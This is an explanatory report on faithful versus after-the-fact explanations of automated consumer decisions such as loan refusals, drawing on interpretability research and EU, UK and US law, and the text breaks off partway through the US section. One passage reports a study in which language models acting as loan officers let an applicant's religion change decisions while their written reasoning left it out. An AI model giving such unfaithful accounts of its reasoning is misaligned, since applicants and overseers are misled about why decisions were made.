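# Faithful and After-the-Fact Explanations of Automated Decisions About Consumers

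## What makes an explanation faithful

Businesses now leave many decisions about consumers to software. A program can refuse a loan, close an account or reject an insurance claim, often without anyone at the business looking at the case first. A decision is *solely automated* when no human takes a meaningful part in it before it takes effect. The business that uses the system is the *deployer*, which may be a different company from the developer that built it. Consumers usually want to know why a decision was made, and the law often entitles them to some kind of answer. But a deployer can give a sensible answer that has nothing to do with how the software reached its result.

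Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of £8,000. She enters her income, rent and job, and the lender's software fetches her credit file and refuses her. The lender then emails her to say that her existing debts are too high for her income. Her debts are rather high, so she believes it, but she cannot tell from the email whether they led to the refusal. The software may have refused her because of a default that belongs to a stranger with a similar name, and a second program may then have picked a plausible reason from a list.

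### Faithful and plausible

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on software that processes language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. For credit refusals, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Here the input is this woman's application, with whatever data the software held about her that day.

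An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. If the application was rejected because of the stranger's default, the email about debts is plausible but unfaithful, which is usually called a *rationalisation*. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd. If a model has learned a link between new phone numbers and default, "You have had your phone number for less than three months" might accurately explain its decision, but most readers would think it was a mistake.

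An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can get an answer wrong and still give a faithful account of the reasoning behind it. Similarly, if an applicant is refused because her file shows a default that isn't hers, "Your file shows a default" is a faithful explanation, and it would alert her to the error.

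Jacovi and Goldberg describe one way an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. One program produces an output, and a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces text to accompany it. The training rewards text that resembles human explanations, whether or not it reflects what the first program did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings with legal consequences, such as a court where a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation there "may be the worst-case scenario", since the judge has no cue to distrust it.

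Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If they are right, reading refusal notices is not enough to check their faithfulness. Explanations can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, although every highlight misdescribes the model. By the same reasoning, if complaints fall after a lender rewrites its refusal emails, the drop is evidence only about how plausible the emails are.

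They also prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use, rather than apply a yes-or-no standard. An explanation leaves out some of the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find inputs where the two diverge. An email that names two factors out of forty is incomplete, but it can still name the right two. Researchers have devised several formal measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

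### When the explanation appears, and whether it is accurate

A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after the decision, in a separate step. Brandes (2026) recounts in *Record Sufficiency* that US courts reviewing government agencies look to the grounds an agency gave when it acted and distrust "post hoc rationalization". Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* that post-hoc methods only approximate a complex model's reasoning, with no guarantee of accuracy, so a right to explanation is feasible only where the model itself is simple enough to read.

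This is too strong as a claim about timing. Suppose the lender uses a points table with a pass mark of 200, and the applicant scores 165, with full marks on everything except debts, where she gets 35 out of 80. The next morning a separate program looks up her points and reports that every point she lost was on debts. That explanation is post-hoc but exact, provided the lender kept her data and the right version of the table. Douglas's worry does apply to methods that build a simpler imitation of a complex model and then explain the imitation. Those explanations are less faithful because the imitation is approximate, and they would be just as unfaithful if the imitation ran at the moment of the decision.

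Conversely, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers, called a *chain of thought*, can be unfaithful even though it precedes the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models the role of loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications and varied one detail at a time. Adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion could change the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, while the finances stayed the same. In one pair of responses, neither of which gave religion as a reason, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan and said creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved the loan.

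On average, applicants from minority religions were approved slightly more often, by 3.7 percentage points. But where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a factor. A lender that filed such reasoning with each refusal would be recording the wrong reason, even though the record was made at the time of the decision.

Models said to be interpretable by design deserve the same caution. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify. They note that attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some words above others, were considered inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on this.

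When an explanation was written still matters as evidence. According to Brandes, readers have no way to distinguish even an accurate account from a rationalisation if someone wrote it after the decision. The loan applicant has the same problem, but if the lender recorded its reasons when it refused her, she can at least rule out that somebody invented them after she complained.

### Explaining the system, explaining the decision, defending it

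*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, distinguishes an account of how a system works in general from an account of one decision. For credit scoring, the general account covers the types of data the system uses, its overall logic and what lenders do with the score. The specific account covers the data that affected the decision about a particular applicant and the weight each item carried. A lender can give the general account before anyone applies, but can normally give the specific one only after the decision. The paper allows that a person could work out the specific account beforehand if the model is simple and fully disclosed.

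It is easy to confuse a description of the whole model with an explanation of one decision. "Income is the most important factor in our model" may be true across a hundred thousand applicants even if a particular refused applicant had an adequate income. If the lender copies that sentence into her refusal letter, the explanation is unfaithful to her case even though the sentence is true of the model.

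People also confuse what caused a decision with what would justify it. Brandes takes from earlier work the view that an explanation describes how a decision came about, whereas a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction but treats the explanation as part of the justification. "People with high debts default more often" is a decent justification for asking about debts, and it stays true whether or not debts played any part in this refusal. The stranger's default caused the refusal but doesn't justify it. A lender answering a complaint may well find it easier to write a justification, because that doesn't require looking at the case.

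### Three kinds of decider

How hard it is to find the cause of a decision depends on the system that made it. The simplest system is a set of *written rules*, such as refusing applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of income or whose credit file shows a default in the past three years. Anyone with the rules and the data can see how they led to a refusal.

But suppose the application breaks both rules, and the lender emails her that it refused because of her debts. Her debts alone were enough for a refusal, but the lender would still have refused her if they had been lower. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of reasons can mean either that the decision depended on the named factors or that those factors were enough to produce it. The email is misleading in the first sense and accurate in the second, so whoever checks it has to settle which claim the lender is making.

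A *statistical scoring model* combines many inputs into one number, such as an estimated chance of default, and the lender refuses any applicant on the wrong side of a cut-off. Because every input can raise or lower the number, no single line in the program accounts for a refusal, and the reasons have to come from an *attribution*, which gives each input a share of the output. Each share depends on the *reference profile*, the set of values with which the method compares the applicant's. Her debts, for example, are high only relative to some other amount. In a plain points table, the lender can calculate the shares with simple arithmetic once it has chosen the reference profile. In models where the effect of one input depends on the others, there can be more than one defensible way to divide the output.

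The third kind of decider is a *language model*, or an *agent* built on one that acts on its own. A language model can process the application as text, perhaps with bank statements and letters attached, and write a decision. An agent may also request documents and send the refusal. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes agents taking on more of the mortgage process, where they cut application times and handle routine servicing. A language model will also give reasons when asked, which is called a *self-explanation*. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how it reached an answer.

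A lender can combine rules for clear refusals, a score for the remaining applications, and a language model that writes the email. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) discusses a similar arrangement in research on human choices, where one system predicts the choice successfully and another then writes a persuasive explanation. Wang suggests asking whether a weaker system could have produced the same explanation. If a program given only the loan application and the word "refused" could have written the same email, the email is no evidence of what decided the case.

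### The human precedent

People produce sincere rationalisations too. In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name, for instance, a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of expected answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Students said they chose Tide because it is the best-known detergent or because their mothers used it, which may well be true but leaves out the influence of the word pairs.

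Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice. On their account, these explanations are right only when the real cause is an obvious one.

People do sometimes know why they choose. Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests knowledge of what caused a mental process, which is different from introspection on the process itself. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people were often highly accurate. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. Their reports correlated with the weights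 inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. They also judged the weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that a person can sincerely give a sensible reason that is wrong and may not notice the error. None of this is evidence about software, but any procedure that selects reasons for their plausibility is likely to fail in the same way. It would explain ordinary refusals correctly but not unusual ones, such as those caused by a mistaken identity, a mistyped income or a trait that the lender may not lawfully use.

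### What a consumer needs the reasons for

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that an explanation should help the person affected understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change for a better result next time. Shanklin and colleagues find related purposes behind US credit notices, which are meant to let consumers correct errors and improve their applications, and to discourage discrimination.

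The value of a faithful explanation is clearest when the data contains an error. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant because her credit file lists a stranger's default. If the lender gives that reason, she can check her file and find the mistake. If it cites her income instead, she has no reason to check, and the same entry could lead another lender to reject her.

Discrimination is harder to catch. The theory behind the US rule is that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues note that this theory fails if a creditor can give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. Even a faithful notice may not reveal discrimination to a single applicant, who cannot see how the lender treated other applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues needed thousands of paired applications to detect an effect of a few percentage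 points. Faithful reasons do, however, give regulators and researchers material to compare across many refusals.

The reasons also affect whether an applicant contests the decision. If she learns that it was based on her debts, and she knows the figures are right, she may sensibly accept it. An unfaithful reason can lead her to give up a good case, or to spend weeks collecting payslips to rebut a point that had no effect on the decision.

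A person who wants a different outcome next time needs a more specific explanation. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured it. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, and it can accurately describe a system's behaviour without revealing the millions of variables inside. They argue that none of their three aims for explanations requires the deployer to expose the system's internal logic, so complexity is a weaker reason for withholding an explanation than it first appears. But the explanation has to be true. If a lender blames an applicant's debts when the obstacle was a past default, she may spend a year paying them down and be refused again.

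Herrewijnen and colleagues treat faithfulness as a condition of usefulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They add that a faithful explanation may still be too technical to act on. For example, a printout of two hundred model weights could be perfectly accurate without helping an applicant decide whether to call the credit bureau or pay off a card.

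## Working out what is owed in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Several overlapping European laws give consumers a right to an explanation. The main one is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The EU has since added a right for borrowers in its Consumer Credit Directive and another in the AI Act. The UK rewrote its own rules on automated decisions in 2025. What a business owes depends on whether software alone made the decision, how seriously the decision affects the consumer, and which of these laws cover the product.

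### Did software alone decide?

The strongest GDPR rights apply to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 prohibits such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the consumer, a law authorises it, or the consumer has explicitly consented. A business that relies on contract or consent must let the consumer obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

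Article 22 of the GDPR still applies if an employee only clicks "confirm". Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. A loan refusal therefore counts as automated if the loan officer sees only a red light from the software and always follows it. If the officer reads the file and sometimes approves red-light applications, Article 22 probably does not apply, and the applicant loses her clearest claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

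Working out what is owed gets harder when one firm produces a score and another acts on it. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its business customers made the actual decisions.

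The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Without this ruling, nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation. SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

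The ruling does not settle how strong the reliance has to be. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so the facts are different for a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several. But having an employee approve each refusal will not help the lender much if the score still determines the outcome. A lender that buys scores would be wise to agree with the agency in advance on how it will get the reasons behind them.

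### Is the effect significant?

The GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect. Recital 71, part of its preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Closing an account ends a contract, and rejecting an insurance claim denies the policyholder money she says she is owed, so there is a good case that both have legal effects. Choosing which advert a consumer sees usually has no legal effect.

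A business would be unwise to assume that a decision is insignificant because little money is at stake. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading judgment on explanations, concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. The case is weak authority for a low threshold, however, because the Court assumed that Article 22 applied and did not discuss whether losing such a contract is a significant effect.

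### Which law applies?

More than one law can cover the same refusal, and they do not all put the duty on the same company.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Who must explain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | The controller, which can be a credit agency | General information at the outset; an explanation on request, normally within a month |
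| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The creditor | On request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person takes part | The deployer | On request, probably from 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The controller | General information at the outset; an explanation on request, normally within a month |

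A *controller* is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The deployer is nearly always a controller. After *SCHUFA*, the credit agency that produced the score may also owe an explanation.

### What the GDPR requires, and when

Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require the controller, in the same words, to tell the consumer that automated decision-making exists and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of that decision-making for her. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the consumer herself. Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, and generally gives it at most a month to provide the information. The controller may not have made a decision at either point, in which case it can only describe how its system works in general.

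Article 15 lets the consumer ask at any time, including after a refusal, when the business has a particular result to explain. The business normally has a month to answer, which it can extend by two months for complex requests.

Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR requires explanations of individual decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished general accounts of a system from specific accounts of one decision, and thought the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not in Article 22, and recitals are not binding by themselves. Article 15 also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which apply before a decision is made. On this view, a refused applicant could learn how the lender scores people but not why it refused her. The Court of Justice took a different view in 2025.

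### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then named Bisnode, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

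The company had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. The company gave her no further information after the judgment, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

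CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the company to supply scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

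The information CK received suggested that she had very good credit, but the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the company had explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires, whether the consumer must be able to verify it, and what happens when disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

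The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 gives consumers "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result. The court relied on the article's purpose, reasoning that consumers cannot effectively exercise their rights to put their point of view and contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The business must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the consumer's data to obtain the particular result.

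Under paragraph 59 of the Court's judgment, a business cannot satisfy the duty by sending a formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Under paragraph 61, the consumer must be able to understand which of her data the system used, however complex the system is. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, meaning a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

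It then said that if the company had not given CK the profile behind the refusal, she could obtain it through the ordinary right of access to her data. The company also had to explain how it had produced that profile and, if the result differed from the one it had reported on the basis of "equal weighting", explain the difference.

### Does "actually applied" mean faithful?

The phrase comes close to defining a faithful explanation, and paragraph 65, on the mismatch, is the best evidence that the Court meant it that way. Dun & Bradstreet's account was short and easy to read, but the Court still required an explanation of the profiling that led to the refusal. A rationalisation would fail the same test, however clear it was. The purpose of the right also supports this reading, since a consumer given a false reason will contest the wrong thing.

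The duty is less precise than the researchers' definition. An explanation of "procedure and principles" could be fairly general. Suppose a lender truthfully tells an applicant that it combined her income, debts and credit history into a score and refused her because the score was below 600, but does not mention that a default on her file accounted for most of the points she lost. This answer is probably not enough, because the Court required an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism. But the judgment never requires the business to name the factors that mattered most. Paragraph 61 is about which data the system used, and a list of forty inputs could satisfy its wording without showing which of them led to the refusal.

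The judgment also sets no standard of accuracy, so lenders that explain a complex model through a simpler approximation have no guidance on how close the approximation must be. A cautious lender should at least check that it gives the right reasons for the applicant in question. An approximation that is right for most customers but wrong for her does not describe what the lender actually applied to her data.

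The Court of Justice was less clear about whether consumers must be able to verify an explanation. The Vienna court had warned that if consumers could not check the information, any controller could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless. It asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the consumer can determine that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice dealt with this question alongside others and did not answer yes or no. It noted that a consumer can check her personal data through the general right of access. That would help an applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's default, but accurate data does not prove that the explanation is true.

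The Court also did not adopt the expert's list, which included the formula and a year of comparison scores. EU law therefore requires the explanation to be true but does not clearly give consumers the means to check it, so a consumer who suspects a false explanation may have to rely on someone else. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need from a business, and courts can order disclosure.

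### When the business claims a trade secret

EU law protects information as a trade secret if the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit model could easily qualify. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data when that would compromise a trade secret.

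The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. Data protection is not an absolute right, and a consumer's access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but these limits do not justify refusing her all information. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides whether the consumer may see all or part of it.

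A business therefore cannot decide its own secrecy claim. The judgment gives little detail on the procedure, such as whether the business must contact the authority each time it withholds information or may wait for a complaint. Secrecy and explanation should conflict less often than businesses suggest, however, because an explanation does not have to include the formula. An applicant can learn that a default led to her refusal without learning how many points a default takes off a score.

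### Is Article 22 about to change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two sets of amendments under the name "Digital Omnibus". One amended the AI Act and is now law. The other would amend the GDPR, and the Commission's version would have loosened Article 22, partly by letting a business treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead.

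The GDPR proposal has not passed. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two will then negotiate. The change to Article 22 seems to have lost support. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped it. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a parliamentary draft that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. For now the existing Article 22 applies, and businesses should not plan around the proposal.

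### Credit decisions in which a person takes part

Lenders have a further duty under the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 and many "buy now, pay later" arrangements, but not mortgages. The directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Each member state puts the rules into its own law, so a lender has to look up the wording in each country where it lends.

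Article 18 of the directive applies where a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This is much wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software produces a score and a loan officer then considers the whole file, the applicant may have no claim under Article 22, but Article 18 still covers her. She can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights.

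A lender that rejects an application must inform the consumer without delay. If the assessment used automated processing, the lender must also say so and explain how to contest the decision. If the rejection was based on a search of a credit database, the lender must give the consumer the search result, details of the database and the categories of data considered. This may be the most useful part of the directive for someone whose file wrongly lists another person's default, because she learns which database to check.

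A lender cannot explain the effect of automated processing on a decision without finding out what that effect was, even though the directive does not use the phrase "actually applied". The directive also refers to "logic", as the GDPR does, so courts will probably borrow from *Dun & Bradstreet* when they interpret it. If an applicant asks about a score the lender bought from an agency, the lender may not be able to find out enough to explain it. The directive still puts the duty on the lender, and telling the applicant that the agency won't share the information explains little.

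### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. The deployer owes the explanation, even if another company built the system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

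The article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those listed under critical infrastructure. The important entries for consumers cover systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank customer whose account was closed on suspicion of fraud will usually have to rely on the GDPR. So will a driver whose motor claim was rejected, because the insurance entry covers only life and health insurance.

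Article 86 is also subsidiary, so it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Article 86 is therefore most relevant to decisions in which a person plays a meaningful part, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. The Consumer Credit Directive has since covered many of those decisions for ordinary loans, so Article 86 now applies mainly to mortgages and life and health insurance.

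BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wants the EU to issue guidelines that give the article more force. It argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* applies to the AI Act too, because the Act uses the same word, "meaningful", and an explanation serves the same purpose in both laws. BEUC says deployers of high-risk systems should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give its reasons for refusing within a short deadline. It also wants consumers to be able to ask for an explanation first and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to the authority that supervises AI systems.

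BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight. That is hard to read into the Act's text, which covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A faithful account of why an insurer raised one customer's premium would not normally reveal whether the developer had validated the model properly. The proposals for unprompted explanations and reasoned refusals are more modest, and would help consumers who do not know a system was involved.

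### Did the 2026 Omnibus postpone Article 86?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, does not change the text of Article 86. The AI Act's *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and no exception mentions Article 86, so on paper its start is not delayed. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list.

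In effect, though, the delay probably does cover Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. One could argue that Article 86 is not delayed, because it refers directly to Annex III, which already lists the systems. Recital 40, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives this argument some support, because it justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and a lender does not need a technical standard to explain why it refused an applicant.

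Under Article 111, as the European Parliament and Council amended it, if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed date in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system that makes decisions today went into service before that date. Read literally, then, no deployer outside the public sector owes a consumer an Article 86 explanation yet.

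Some lenders may not owe an explanation under the AI Act even after the delay ends. A scoring system installed in 2025 could stay outside the Act until its design changes significantly. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so much will depend on whether retraining counts as such a change. The Omnibus also delayed the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, because that duty is in the postponed part of Chapter III. None of this affects lenders' duties under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, so they gain little from the delay.

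### The United Kingdom

The UK has moved away from the EU model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A refusal that closely follows a credit score is therefore more likely to count as solely automated, even if an employee signed it off.

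The larger change is that most solely automated decisions no longer need a special justification. A UK lender does not have to show that automation was necessary for a contract, or obtain explicit consent, before refusing someone automatically. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or religion. For all significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires the business to give the consumer information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers adjust parts of these rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

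"Information about the decision" is vague and could mean no more than telling the applicant that software refused her. But the same article entitles her to contest the refusal, which she can hardly do without knowing the reason, so a business that gives no reason is taking a risk. The UK version of Article 15 still entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but do not have to follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both cases after the UK left the EU. A UK consumer therefore cannot cite the words "actually applied" as settled law.

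*Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, written in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, is the best-known guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It distinguishes between explaining how an organisation designs and runs its system and explaining the outcome in a particular case. It also recommends giving people the reasons for a decision in plain, non-technical language. The guidance is not binding and is older than Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO has been revising its advice on automated decisions to fit the new Act, so a business should check for the current version before relying on that advice or the 2020 guidance.

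UK borrowers also have an older and more concrete right. Under section 157 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses an application for most kinds of regulated credit because of information from a credit reference agency must say so when it tells the applicant about the refusal, and must give the agency's name and contact details. The woman who was refused £8,000 because of a stranger's default would know which agency to ask for her file, but section 157 would not require the lender to tell her which entry had counted against her.

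## Working out what is owed in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 15 of the GDPR. Whether a consumer can get reasons depends on the product, the source of the data and the state she lives in. Credit has the strongest federal rules, but they do not help someone whose bank closes her checking account, because a deposit account is not credit. Federal benefits law requires employer health and disability plans to give specific reasons for denying a claim. States handle most other insurance disputes, and many require insurers to explain a denial. California and Colorado will also have rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

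| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A creditor refuses credit or worsens its terms | Normally 30 days after a completed application | Action on an account because of default, delinquency or inactivity |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | An adverse decision that rests at least partly on a consumer report | None fixed for the notice | Decisions that use only the application and the business's own records |
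| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision by technology that replaces human decision-making, if the consumer asks | 45 days after the request, extendable to 90 | Smaller businesses; most data that federal financial privacy law covers |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An adverse decision that an automated output materially influenced | 30 days after the decision | Fraud prevention, content moderation, most insurers |

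### Credit: the factors "actually considered or scored"

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. The Act and Regulation B, which implements it, also require creditors to send an *adverse action notice* when they refuse credit, refuse to lend roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested, or close an individual customer's account or worsen its terms. This requirement applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

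A creditor normally has 30 days to send a notice after receiving a completed application or taking action on an existing account. If it offers different terms and the applicant does not accept them, it has 90 days from the offer. The notice can either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the creditor has 30 days to answer.

The reasons a creditor gives must be specific and must be the *principal reasons*, meaning the few factors that mattered most. The creditor cannot simply tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

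The official interpretation of Regulation B adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system produced the refusal, the creditor may name only factors the system scored and may not omit any that was a principal reason. This effectively requires explanations to be faithful, and it predates the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" by decades.

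The interpretation also puts accuracy ahead of plausibility. In its example, when the age of the applicant's car was the actual reason, the creditor has to give it, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

In other respects the interpretation requires rather little. A creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" and leave her to guess whether hers was too short. The interpretation also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, but it doesn't define how important a reason must be to count as principal. It lets creditors choose among methods for selecting the reasons, so two lenders could give different reasons for the same score.

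When a lender combines written rules, a score and human judgement, the interpretation requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If a rule refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant's score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then turns the applicant down, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

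Regulation B is harder to apply to language models. It classifies every method of evaluating applicants as either a statistically sound scoring system or a "judgmental" system, which includes everything else. A language model that reads an application and writes a decision is probably judgmental, unless the lender has derived and validated it as a scoring system. The interpretation says that reasons in a judgmental system must relate to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, but no person makes the decision here. The lender must still meet the general requirement that reasons be accurate.

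### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, from May 2022, the CFPB said that a creditor could not lawfully use a model for a decision if it could not give specific and accurate reasons for that decision, and rejected the argument that a model could be too complicated to explain. It also warned that a creditor relying on a post-hoc approximation of its model must be able to validate that approximation.

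The September 2023 circular concerned the sample form attached to Regulation B, which lists common reasons with a box beside each. Some creditors ticked the box closest to their actual reason, and the CFPB objected that this box may be inaccurate or too vague. For instance, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough.

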